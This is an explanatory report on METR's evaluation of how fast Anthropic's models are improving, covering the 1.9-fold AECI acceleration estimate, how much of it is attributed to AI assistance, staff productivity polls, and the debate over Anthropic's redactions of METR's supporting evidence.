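The central estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it said it would not be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3.

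Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could still explain the data as a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9-fold estimate, then without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Naam cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can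 be true, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. The economists' finding still leaves the 80% figure open to dispute.

Staff surveys do little to resolve this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Making individuals faster also doesn't speed up a company's research by the same factor, because promising ideas still need expensive experiments.

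Estimates of how much individual productivity gains speed up overall progress differ widely. Anthropic's staff had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, whereas Anthropic thought that even doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold gain. If overall progress grows as a fixed power of individual productivity, a twelvefold gain implies a speedup of 2.7 times on Greenblatt's figures and 1.6 times on Anthropic's, both within METR's range.

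The 1.9-fold estimate of the acceleration has the weaknesses of the index it is based on. Its confidence interval doesn't account for Lewis's objection that a point at the top of the scale may not equal a point lower down. METR lists other reasons the estimate might be too high, including AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to verify and the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

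Outsiders can't do much to weigh these possibilities, because METR's report of about 100 pages was published without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it under an agreement that allowed it to redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, which relied on redacted material, and disclose that they did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its own researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence even with full access to it.

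Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish said that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That risk is real if the evidence describes research methods, but it is a weaker reason for withholding benchmark scores, which would let outsiders recalculate the 1.9 without learning how Anthropic trained the models. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with the detail in OpenAI's reports. However, those reports contain OpenAI's measurements of itself, whereas METR reached its own conclusions about Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group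 says* reports that METR judged the company's public risk report in August to have understated the acceleration.
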